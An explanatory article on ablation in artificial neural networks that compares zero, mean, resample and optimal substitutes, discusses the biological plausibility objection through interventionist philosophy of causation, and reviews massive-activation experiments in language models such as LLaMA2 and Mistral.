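# Biological plausibility objections to ablating artificial neural networks, and how to read the effect sizes

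## What ablation is and what the objection says

Ablation is a method for finding out what a part of a neural network does. A researcher disables the part, runs the network again on the same inputs and records how much its performance falls. Neuroscientists had long studied brains this way, through injuries and surgical lesions, before machine-learning researchers applied the method to artificial neural networks. The biological plausibility objection is that no working brain sets a hand-picked group of cells to exactly zero, so the fall in performance may be poor evidence of what the disabled part normally does.

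### Units, activations and the forward pass

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. A typical unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit with no bias receives the numbers 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −0.3. The sum is 0.7. A common nonlinear function, the rectifier, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.7. If the second weight were −1.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the activation 0. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

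A forward pass is one complete calculation from input to output. In a language model, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe it, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds two terms to it:

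$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$. The term $a^{l}$ comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier tokens, and $f^{l}$ comes from a feed-forward block that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. A "unit" can be any element of this calculation whose activation a researcher can read and overwrite: a single neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that apply one filter across an image), an attention head, or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons).

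### An ablation, step by step

One example prompt, from Rai and colleagues, is "The capital city of France is". The researcher first runs the model on it normally and stores the output, in which "Paris" should have a high probability. She then chooses the units to ablate, say one attention head, and a value to replace the head's activation. Next she runs the model again on the same prompt with the same weights, but overwrites the head's activation as soon as the model has computed it, so every later layer works with the substitute. Finally she compares the two outputs, usually averaging the results over many prompts. Some researchers overwrite weights instead. Setting a rectifier unit's incoming weights and bias to zero has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every input.

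The choice of substitute matters enough that a report of an ablation is incomplete without it.

| Type | What replaces the activation | What the replacement removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Everything the unit contributed, including any constant part |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a stated set of inputs | Whatever varies across that set |
| Resample ablation | The unit's value on another input | Whatever varies, with information about the other input in its place |
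| Noise ablation | The original value plus random numbers | More or less of the signal, depending on the size of the noise |
| Optimal ablation | The one constant that does the least damage to the model's output | Whatever varies, with as little disturbance as a constant allows |

Li and Janson (2024) propose optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They classify it as "total", along with zero, mean and resample ablation, because the substitute does not depend on the current input. Adding noise is only partial ablation, since the original value is still in the sum.

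Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation preserve whatever is the same across the chosen inputs. If all the prompts ask for capital cities, a mean over those prompts keeps the information that the answer is a capital and loses only the information about which country. A researcher can use this by picking a second prompt that differs in a single respect, such as Italy for France, which many papers call counterfactual ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that counterfactual ablation reduced accuracy more than zero or mean ablation did, and explains that it points the model towards a particular wrong answer.

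In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "ablation" mainly for zeroing and "activation patching" for copying in values from another run. Miller and colleagues instead treat patching as one kind of ablation, which is more convenient when the dispute is about which values to substitute.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest effect size is the drop in accuracy, the percentage of inputs the network gets right. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review experiments that measured this drop in image classifiers. As researchers deleted more neurons, networks that had only memorised their training images lost accuracy faster than networks that generalised to new images.

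Accuracy registers only whether the top answer changed. The change in log-probability is finer:

$$\Delta = \ln p_{\text{ablated}} - \ln p_{\text{clean}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the change is −1.39 nats, and a change of −1 nat always means that the probability has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7.

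Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before the ablation, $P$, with the one after it, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows with any difference between them, including a shift of probability among wrong answers. It also rises when an ablation improves performance, which happens when the ablated unit had been lowering the probability of the correct answer.

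These measures can rank the same interventions differently. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and on one input an ablation lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.55. The log probability falls by 0.55 nats and the KL divergence is 0.41 nats, but accuracy doesn't change because the answer is still right. On another input the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a drop of only 0.04 nats in log probability, and the answer becomes wrong. Raw probability has a similar problem because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to an answer's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They put most trust in the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. In tests on the language model GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*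 (2023) found that probability gave the last token of a sentence's subject more importance than the logit difference did.

### How biological neurons differ

The artificial unit is a simplified neuron. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) compares the unit's weighted sum to a cell's membrane voltage below the threshold for firing, and its activation to a firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) per second. The paper also notes that most artificial networks have no internal noise, so the same input always produces the same activations. Another difference it lists is that one artificial unit can raise the activity of some targets and lower that of others, whereas biological neurons are mostly either excitatory or inhibitory.

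Many neurons fire at a baseline rate even when nothing relevant is happening, so a fall below baseline can carry information just as a rise can. If a cell's baseline is ten spikes per second, silence may be a strong signal to the cells downstream. Attention, arousal and chemical modulators also scale a neuron's response up or down while leaving its preferences largely intact, which is called gain modulation. This changes the ordinary response $r$ to $g \times r$, where $g$ might move from 1 to 0.8 or 1.3. Zero ablation corresponds to $g = 0$.

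### From brain lesions to artificial networks

In a lesion study, researchers infer that a brain region takes part in producing a behaviour if the behaviour suffers when the region is damaged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of methods for interpreting networks, discusses ablation alongside such studies and adds that ablations can establish whether a network uses a concept, but not how. In neuroscience, the evidence comes from accidental damage in people, deliberate lesions in animals, and optogenetic silencing, which uses light to suppress genetically modified cells. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists these alongside the replacement values used for artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues note that ablation is more practical in artificial networks, because anyone can ablate any unit and observe every other unit's response, while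 ablating a single neuron in a living brain is technically difficult.

Early papers took the analogy quite literally. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) ablated a network that steers a robot as it guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They expected to find two properties of brains, resilience to damage and localisation of function (different areas doing different jobs). They trained the network from scratch five times. In each trained copy, they divided the second-to-last layer into ten groups of neurons, set the weights and biases of one group at a time to zero, and recorded how the sideways and turning movements changed on 24 images of wires. A clustering algorithm sorted the 50 ablations into six types, each with members from at least four of the five copies. No single ablation eliminated the robot's ability to perform a movement.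 Lillian and colleagues concluded that the network localises function as the human brain does and resists damage.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. The clusters were only moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.309 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. Lillian and colleagues name the coarse grouping and the small dataset as weaknesses. The intervention is also a problem. Each ablation shifted the movement in one direction regardless of the image, roughly as one would expect if zeroing had removed a constant push that the group supplied on every input. A group can supply a constant push without being specialised for turns in that direction, and mean ablation would have left most of the push in place.

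The study also conflates two kinds of claim. The experiment directly supports the claim that zeroing a certain group moves the robot to the right, which is only about the network. The claim that the network is organised like a brain is also about brains, so it needs evidence that the two kinds of damage are comparable. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) keeps these kinds of claim separate. It disrupts subsets of a model's parameters and checks whether the model's internal representations still predict brain activity during language comprehension. If they don't, this shows that the prediction depended on those parameters, but the paper explicitly does not infer that the cortex runs the same algorithm.

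### Three versions of the objection

Much of the argument over biological plausibility comes from treating three different objections as one. Each casts doubt on a different inference, and one can apply to an experiment when the others don't.

**The silenced state never occurs in normal operation.** Training fits a network's weights to the activation patterns that ordinary inputs produce. An ablation can push later layers outside that range, and Rai and colleagues warn that performance may then fall because the activations are unlike those in training, whatever the unit used to contribute. Li and Janson divide the damage into two effects. Deletion is the loss of information that the unit carried about the input, and only this effect reflects the unit's importance. Spoofing is the harm from false information in the value that replaces the unit's activation. That value can make later layers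 treat the input as a different one or leave them with a combination of signals that never arose in training.

Whether a substitute value is unnatural depends on the unit. A rectifier unit may output zero on half of all inputs, but an attention head may never output all zeros. An average can also be unnatural: if a pair of activations always lies on a circle, their mean can be at the centre, a value no real input produces. Even a value copied from another real input can be inconsistent with the network's other activations on the current input. Similarly, in brains, a single cell often falls silent for a while, but a chosen population rarely stays silent regardless of what the animal sees or does.

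This version of the objection challenges the inference from the size of the drop to the unit's role in ordinary operation. The causal claim that the substitution changed the output by that amount is still safe, because the researcher altered nothing else. Although it is called a biological plausibility objection, this version concerns the network itself and doesn't depend on any comparison with brains.

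**Natural brain damage differs from ablation.** A stroke kills a patch of tissue, including fibres that only pass through it, and degenerative disease can leave cells alive but working badly. *Built to Last* (2018), a simulation of the moth's olfactory system, found that ablation approximates more realistic injury poorly in layers with few, specialised neurons, but adequately in layers where thousands of similar neurons pool their signals. The objection threatens inferences from a damaged network to a damaged brain. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) relies on such an inference when it argues that matching errors in a perturbed model and in stroke patients are evidence of related computations. Researchers have therefore tried other kinds of damage, such as the added noise in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*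 (2026) and the scrambled weights in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026).

The biological plausibility objection does not affect claims about the network alone. An engineer who wants to know which attention heads supply the name of a capital does not need her intervention to resemble a stroke. For claims about the brain, answering the separate complaint that ablation puts the network in unnatural states does not answer this objection. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports qualitatively similar results when it replaces weights with their means instead of zeros. This gives some reassurance about the choice of zero, but replacing weights with their means resembles a stroke no more than zeroing them does.

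**Brains adjust activity by degrees.** Let $F(g)$ be a network's performance when a researcher multiplies a unit's activation by $g$. Zero ablation measures the difference between $F(1)$ and $F(0)$. Gain modulation moves $g$ only slightly from 1, and that difference does not determine performance at the values in between. Suppose a later unit needs only 30 per cent of the usual signal to cross its threshold. Halving the signal then has no effect on the behaviour, although zeroing it abolishes the behaviour. Someone who had seen only the ablation might conclude that the behaviour rises and falls with the signal, which is false over most of the range.

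This version of the objection challenges the inference from "performance collapses without the unit" to "performance depends on the unit's exact level". For networks, that matters to anyone who hopes to adjust behaviour by turning a unit up or down. For brains, it weakens the argument that if silencing a population abolishes a behaviour, the animal normally controls that behaviour by varying the population's activity. The objection does not challenge the claim that the unit is necessary under the stated substitution. Small adjustments can also mislead. Li and Janson object to gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, because gradients can misjudge a component's overall importance in a strongly nonlinear network.

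## When an unnatural intervention can still show a cause

When a researcher zeroes an attention head and reruns the network on the same prompt, any change in the output is due to the zeroing, even if the head never outputs zeros on real text. Philosophers of science have set out the conditions an experiment must meet to support this inference, and none of them requires the intervention to be natural. Their theory also explains why the size of the change is much harder to interpret than the fact that a change occurred.

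### The conditions on an intervention

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, James Woodward sets out the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. It is hard to say what the right way is. A low barometer reading often precedes a storm because low air pressure produces both. If someone turns the dial by hand, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and the chance of a storm stays the same. Judea Pearl writes $P(Y \mid X=x)$ for the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value x, and $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ for its probability when someone sets X to x. The two probabilities differ for the barometer and the storm.

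Woodward and his fellow philosopher Christopher Hitchcock list four conditions that a manipulation must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y. Overwriting a unit's activation meets all four.

1. *The manipulation alone determines X.* Overwriting an activation cuts the unit off from everything that normally drives it. Adding noise, which is only a partial ablation, does not.
2. *The manipulation affects Y only through X.* A drug trial breaks this condition if the mere act of taking a pill helps patients recover. Brain surgery can break it too, by cutting fibres that only pass through the target. Code that overwrites one activation has no such side effects.
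3. *Nothing that causes the manipulation also affects Y by another route.* A researcher would break this condition if she ablated a unit only on hard prompts and compared the results with normal runs on easy ones. Running every prompt both ways avoids the problem.
4. *The manipulation leaves all other causes of Y alone, except those on the path from X to Y.* The weights and the earlier layers stay as they were. Later layers do change, but only because the unit did.

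None of the four conditions restricts the value that X takes. In Pearl's version, an intervention replaces the equation that normally determines X with "X = x" and leaves every other equation alone, whether or not any natural process could do the same. Other philosophers add that the intervention must be possible. Woodward suggests requiring only that a theory can describe the intervention coherently and predict its result, so even a physically impossible intervention may qualify. Ablating an artificial network is clearly possible, since researchers do it every day. The fact that no working brain does the same thing to itself is therefore no objection to a causal claim about a network.

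More natural manipulations can fit Woodward's conditions for an intervention less well. Multiplying an activation by 0.8 resembles gain modulation, but the unit's ordinary inputs still help determine the result, so strictly it is an intervention on the gain, not on the activation. Researchers who compare networks with brains often use "intervention" more loosely than Woodward does, and Grujičić and Illari say in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain* that they do so themselves.

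Observation alone often cannot settle which units matter. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, fitted two statistical models that predict activity in the fusiform face area from one layer of the image classifier AlexNet. This area of human visual cortex responds strongly to faces. The two models predicted new brain data about equally well. For each model, they then silenced the 1 per cent of AlexNet units with the largest weights and measured the loss of accuracy in each of 1,000 image categories. The two patterns of loss had a correlation of only 0.149, so the units that each model relied on most had quite different effects on recognition. The experiment did not establish which pattern is closer to the effects of damage in people.

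### One effect for each pair of values

In the interventionist account, a cause has no single effect size. Woodward defines the causal effect of changing X from one value to another, against a background B that fixes the other causes of Y:

$$\text{effect} = Y_{do(X=x),\,B} - Y_{do(X=x'),\,B}$$

For a zero ablation, x is zero, x′ is the unit's normal value on the prompt, and B is the prompt and the rest of the network. The experiment measures only the effect of replacing x′ with x, given B. In a nonlinear network, other pairs of values and other prompts can give different effects.

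A small example makes the consequences clear. Suppose a unit's activation $a$ is 4, 5 or 6, equally often, and the network's output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-3) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-a)$$

where ReLU stands for the rectifier. The first term is the normal route from the unit to the output. The second term is a hidden pathway: it is zero unless $a$ falls below 2, which never happens on ordinary inputs. The clean outputs are therefore 1, 2 and 3.

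Mean ablation sets $a$ to 5 every time, so the output is always 2. The absolute changes are 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 2/3.

Resample ablation replaces $a$ with a random draw from 4, 5 and 6. Of the nine equally likely combinations of original and substitute, three leave the output unchanged, four change it by 1 and two change it by 2, so the mean change is 8/9.

Zero ablation sets the first term to zero, which lowers the output by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the input, or by 2 on average. It also changes the second term to −3 × 2 = −6. The output is now −6 on every input, so the absolute changes are 7, 8 and 9, with a mean of 8. Losing the normal route accounts for only 2 of that mean change. The other 6 comes from a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

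Zero ablation therefore gives an effect twelve times as large as mean ablation does, in the same network and for the same unit. Comparing this network with two simpler ones shows how little the larger number says about normal operation:

| Output of the network | Clean outputs | Mean ablation | Resample ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − 3) − 3·ReLU(2 − a) | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 8 |
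| a − 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 5 |
| ReLU(a − 3) | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 2 |

The three networks behave identically on ordinary inputs, and no experiment that keeps $a$ between 4 and 6 could distinguish them. A measure of the unit's contribution to ordinary behaviour should therefore give the same number for all three, but zero ablation gives 8, 5 and 2. Zero ablation still correctly shows that each output depends on the unit. So an unnatural intervention can show that an output depends on a unit, but the size of the effect does not necessarily measure the unit's contribution to ordinary behaviour.

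The normal contribution has more than one reasonable measure. The figure of 2 counts everything the normal route supplies, including the part that is the same on every input. The figure of 2/3 counts only what is lost when the unit stops varying. A researcher has to decide which quantity she wants before she can choose a substitute value. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* argues more generally that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention can reliably identify it. Zero ablation reliably identifies what the network does when $a$ is 0, but it is unsuitable for measuring how much the unit contributes when $a$ is 4, 5 or 6.

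An unnatural value does not inflate the effect by itself. Like 0, the value 2.5 never occurs on ordinary inputs, but setting $a$ to 2.5 in the first network switches off the normal route without opening the hidden one, so the mean change is exactly 2. The inflation depends on how the rest of the network responds to the substitute. A researcher who cannot write down the network's equation cannot know in advance that 0 will open the hidden route and 2.5 will not.

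A zero ablation shows only that the output differs between the unit's normal value and zero. Suppose the normal route did not exist and the output were −3·ReLU(2 − $a$). On ordinary inputs the output would always be 0, and moving $a$ anywhere between 4 and 6 would have no effect. Zero ablation would still change the output from 0 to −6. By Woodward's standard the unit is a cause of the output, since some intervention on it makes a difference, but it plays no part in producing ordinary behaviour. To claim that the output depends on the unit within its natural range, a researcher has to move the unit within that range. This matters in practice because researchers have found hidden pathways in trained networks too.

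### Gregory's radio

The British psychologist Richard Gregory made a related argument about brains. In an interview for Web of Stories, he says that removing a part of a machine or a brain leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works differently because the internal environment has changed. He calls this a "logical problem" for using ablation to work out what each part does, and recalls raising it in his first paper, at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence.

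The best-known example of this argument is a radio. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, because the rest of the circuit now amplifies its own output. The removal causes the howl, but this doesn't show that the resistor, or any other part of the radio, is there to suppress howls. The resistor may set a voltage that the amplifier needs. An engineer can work this out from the circuit diagram, but not just by removing parts and listening.

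In the worked example, the −6 from the hidden pathway corresponds to the radio's howl. The altered system produces it, and its size depends on the parts that remain. The radio example also shows that a researcher can misdescribe the missing function as well as mismeasure its size. Suppose the output of −6 made a language model repeat the same word endlessly. A researcher might then report that the unit prevents repetition, even though on ordinary inputs there was no tendency towards repetition for it to counteract.

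The parts that remain after an ablation can also hide its effect. In macaques, cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, only slightly weakened the correlation between activity in the two halves. The correlation fell drastically when researchers also cut a smaller bundle, according to Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021), in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*. The first cut alone would have suggested that the corpus callosum contributed very little. Woodward's definition allows for this because the background B includes the state of every alternative route.

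Gregory's argument still allows brains to be analysed. In the interview he accepts that different parts of the brain do different jobs, at least very broadly. *The brain as an engineering problem* (Gregory, 1961) also criticised the Gestalt psychologists for appealing to the special unity of organisms, which he thought discouraged further enquiry. He objects to inferring a function from a symptom without a hypothesis about how the whole system works. Once there is such a hypothesis, an ablation can test it.

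### Craver's three kinds of experiment

Neuroscientists deal with this problem partly by combining ablation with other experiments. *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (Craver, 2002) describes three kinds of experiment that link a mechanism to its parts.

In an activation experiment, researchers have the whole system perform its task and record what a part does. For example, recordings from rats in a maze revealed cells in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, that fire when the rat is in a particular place. These recordings do not show that the cells help the rat navigate, because something else could cause both the firing and the navigation.

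Researchers can partly exclude such a common cause with an interference experiment, in which they disable the part and measure the effect on the task. Craver's example is the NMDA receptor, a molecule that helps strengthen connections between neurons. Researchers deleted a gene for the receptor in one region of the hippocampus in mice. The connections there no longer strengthened normally, the place cells became much less precise, and the mice had trouble learning where a platform was hidden in a pool. Craver notes that such a deletion is a form of cell damage. It may disturb the cell, or the organisation of the brain, in ways unrelated to the receptor's normal function.

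Additive experiments address that weakness by enhancing the part. Another team altered adult mice so that they made more of a form of the receptor that is common in young animals. These mice learned faster than normal ones and remembered for longer. General damage to cells could explain why the first group of mice did badly, but it is unlikely to explain why the second group did well. Craver adds that predictably improving memory also helps to rule out a common cause. He argues that each kind of experiment, including the additive kind, has a different weakness, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one alone.

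The same reasoning applies to the rectifier example. Raising $a$ by 1 on every input raises the output by 1 in all three networks in the table, but has no effect in the network with only a hidden pathway. An additive experiment would thus reveal the case in which zero ablation has a large effect even though the unit contributes nothing to ordinary behaviour.

Craver later developed these ideas into a theory called mutual manipulability, on which a component belongs to a mechanism if changing either the component or the behaviour of the whole changes the other. Critics objected to stretching Woodward's account to cover the relation between a whole and its parts. Nobody can change what a whole mechanism does without changing at least one of its parts, so such a change is not surgical in the usual sense. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, call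 the criticism decisive. Craver, Glennan and Povich responded with a revised theory in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that this revision reduces the relation to ordinary causal mediation, in which one event affects another through an intermediate step. Ablating a network can still show a cause on either view, because the input affects the unit and the unit affects the output, which is an ordinary causal chain.

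### Weber's biologically normal interventions

Even if unnatural interventions can reveal causes, some causes may deserve more attention than others. Oxygen is a cause of every house fire, but investigators name a cause such as faulty wiring. Philosophers call this choice causal selection. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, proposes that biologists often choose causes by considering only biologically normal interventions. Such an intervention satisfies Woodward's definition and makes a change that a natural process could also have made and that the organism can survive.

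Weber's main example is the way cells make proteins. A cell joins amino acids in the order given by the sequence of a messenger RNA (mRNA) molecule, and transfer RNA (tRNA) molecules match the amino acids to the mRNA. Biologists say that the mRNA determines the protein's sequence and treat tRNA as part of the machinery. Woodward's account does not by itself justify treating the two differently, because an experimenter with unlimited powers could make one mRNA yield any protein of a given length by exchanging the tRNAs at each step, just as she could by rewriting the mRNA.

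The two manipulations differ in biological normality. Mutations change mRNA sequences naturally, and cells usually survive. If a cell's tRNAs matched codons to different amino acids, many of its other proteins would come out wrong and the cell would die. We can imagine swapping in different tRNAs to make a single protein and removing them immediately afterwards, but no natural process does this. Weber therefore excludes such manipulations when explaining why biologists single out genes and mRNA.

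Weber's rule is probably the best philosophical support for the biological plausibility objection. In the worked example, ordinary inputs can produce a value of 4, 5 or 6 but never 0, so a similar rule would exclude the zero ablation. But Weber says in a note that he does not deny that tRNA is causally relevant, and that expressing this relevance requires some interventions on it. Biological normality helps to decide which causes belong in an explanation of how organisms live, but it does not determine what counts as a cause.

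Weber also does not require the method to be natural. A technical intervention can count as normal if a natural process could have had the same result, as is often true in genetic engineering. By this standard, a researcher may use a computer to overwrite an activation, or a laser to silence a neuron, as long as the system could reach the resulting state by itself.

Deciding which states a system could reach is difficult. One option is to count only the variation that actually occurs in some population, as the philosopher Ken Waters does. Weber objects that mRNA hardly varies in immature red blood cells, which make only one protein, haemoglobin, yet it determines the protein's sequence there just as it does in other cells. Mean ablation can miss a constant contribution in the same way. If $a$ were 5 on every prompt in a researcher's set, mean ablation would have no effect, although the unit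 would be supplying 2 to the output each time. A wider set of prompts might reveal the contribution, but the researcher would then have to decide how wide the set should be.

Philosophers also disagree about which variation to count when comparing causes in cells. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* replaces biological normality with biological possibility as the criterion. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* points out that some of Weber's critics count only actual variation, while he counts all biologically normal variation, and that the influence of each molecule depends on the standard used. Two researchers who ablate the same network can likewise rank its units differently because they chose different sets of inputs, even when they agree on every measurement.

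### The comparison with artificial stimuli

Neuroscientists who stimulate or silence brain tissue face the same objection that their interventions are unnatural. They intervene anyway because, as Klink and colleagues explain, perturbation can show that a structure is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, whereas observation typically yields only correlations. One defence compares these interventions to laboratory stimuli. Animals rarely encounter flashing gratings or pure tones outside the laboratory, yet researchers learn a great deal about vision and hearing from how animals respond to them. By this argument, if an artificial stimulus is acceptable, an artificial change inside the brain should be acceptable too.

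The comparison is a sound defence of causal inference, since a response to a grating is a real effect of the grating even though gratings are rare in nature. It is a weaker defence of effect sizes, because a grating and an ablation act at different points. A grating enters through the eye, and the intact visual system produces all the activity that follows. That activity may be unusual, but it is still consistent with the connections between the neurons. An ablation overrides the network's connections at one point and leaves everything upstream unchanged, so it can produce a combination of activations that no image could.

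An intervention that enters through the eye can also produce abnormal activity. Grujičić and Illari discuss an experiment in which Bashivan and colleagues used an artificial network to design images for macaques. The images drove selected sites in V4, a visual area of the cortex, beyond the highest activity the researchers had seen with a set of naturalistic images. The network also accurately predicted the responses to these new images. Grujičić and Illari accept this as progress in predicting and controlling the brain, but they conclude that it does not yet explain how the brain recognises objects, because the evidence does not show which parts perform which operations.

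Artificial stimuli therefore share a weakness with ablation. A neuron's response to an extreme image shows what the neuron can do, but not how strongly it responds to ordinary scenes. Vision scientists can measure that by also showing the animal natural images. Researchers can check an ablation in a similar way, by repeating the experiment with substitute values from the unit's natural range and seeing how much of the effect remains.

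## Experiments that change what replaces a silenced unit

Several teams have tested whether an ablation's effect depends on the value that replaces a unit's activation as well as on what the unit normally does. They kept the network, the ablated units and the inputs the same and changed only the replacement value. This made almost no difference in some networks, but in others it determined whether the network worked normally or collapsed.

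### An image classifier in which zero did less damage than the mean

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used ablation to compare networks that memorise their training images with networks that generalise. They first tested two replacements for an ablated channel's output, using convolutional networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. One replacement was zero, and the other was the channel's average over the training set, calculated separately for each position in the image. They measured accuracy as they ablated more and more channels. Zero reduced accuracy significantly less, and they used it for all their other ablations.

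The rectifier probably explains this result, which may look odd because the mean is supposed to be the typical value. Suppose a rectifier unit outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the other nine. Its mean is 1, a value it never produces. Zeroing the unit changes its activation by 10 on one image and by nothing on the other nine, an average change of 1. Setting it to 1 changes the activation by 9 on one image and by 1 on the other nine, an average change of 1.8. The constant with the smallest average absolute change is always the median, which is zero for a unit that is silent on most images. The mean gives a smaller average than zero only if the changes are squared (9 against 10 here).

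The mean looks like an even worse replacement when many channels are ablated at once. Later layers then receive a faint trace of every missing feature on every image, whereas a real photograph contains a few features strongly and most not at all. Morcos and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they warned that performance would probably fall drastically if a researcher fixed a unit at a value it hardly ever took in training.

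Training can also expose a network to silenced units. Dropout sets a random fraction of the units to zero at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout fractions of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, then ablated units progressively. Accuracy hardly fell until the ablated fraction reached the dropout fraction. The objection that the silenced state never occurs is hard to apply to such a network, at least up to the dropout fraction, because training silenced units at every step.

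### Four activations in a language model

Language models gave the opposite result. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the token vectors inside LLaMA2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. For a short sentence, the vectors at one layer contain roughly 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of about 0.2. At most four are far larger, and the largest exceeds 2,000. These "massive activations" occur only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, always in the same two positions in the vector. Their values barely depend on the text. Over 100 long passages, the largest had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0.

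Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the forward pass run normally. They measured accuracy on five tests of reading and reasoning, and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens.

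| Model | Substitute | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Mean accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

An accuracy of 37 per cent is no better than guessing, because three of the tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. So zeroing at most four numbers destroyed the model's ability to do the tests, while replacing the same numbers with their averages lowered its accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point.

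The zero ablation shows that the model depends on very large values in those places, and the mean ablation shows that it does not depend on the small variation around them. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input. They also found that, in later layers, other tokens attend mostly to the tokens with massive activations, which adds a nearly constant term to the output of the attention heads. A researcher who had run only the zero ablation might have concluded that these four activations store much of the model's information about language, while one who had run only the mean ablation might have dismissed them as useless.

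As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations and found no loss of performance, so zeroing a few activations does not by itself break the model. The control does not match the size of the disturbance, because zeroing an activation changes it by its full magnitude, whether that is 0.2 or 2,557.

A calculation suggests how so few numbers could do so much harm. Before each block, LLaMA2-7B divides a token's vector by its root mean square. The vector has 4,096 entries, so one entry of 2,557 is enough to make the root mean square at least

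$$\frac{2557}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 40$$

and an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.005 or less. If a researcher zeroes the massive entries, the divisor collapses and thousands of ordinary entries at that token become many times larger. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, describe this distortion of the divisor, but their own experiments suggest that it is not the whole story. When they trained a model of about a billion weights without the usual normalisation, attention still concentrated on particular tokens, although less strongly.

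### The same test in more models

Owen and colleagues repeated the intervention in 17 language models that have massive activations. They calculated the means on one collection of text, separately for the first token and for later ones, and tested the models on other collections. Here are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
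| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing units with their mean value was harmless in almost every case. Replacing them with zero ranged from harmless to catastrophic, even within one family of models. In Gemma 3, for example, zeroing raised the perplexity of the 4-billion-parameter version from 6.88 to 172 but hardly affected the smaller and larger versions.

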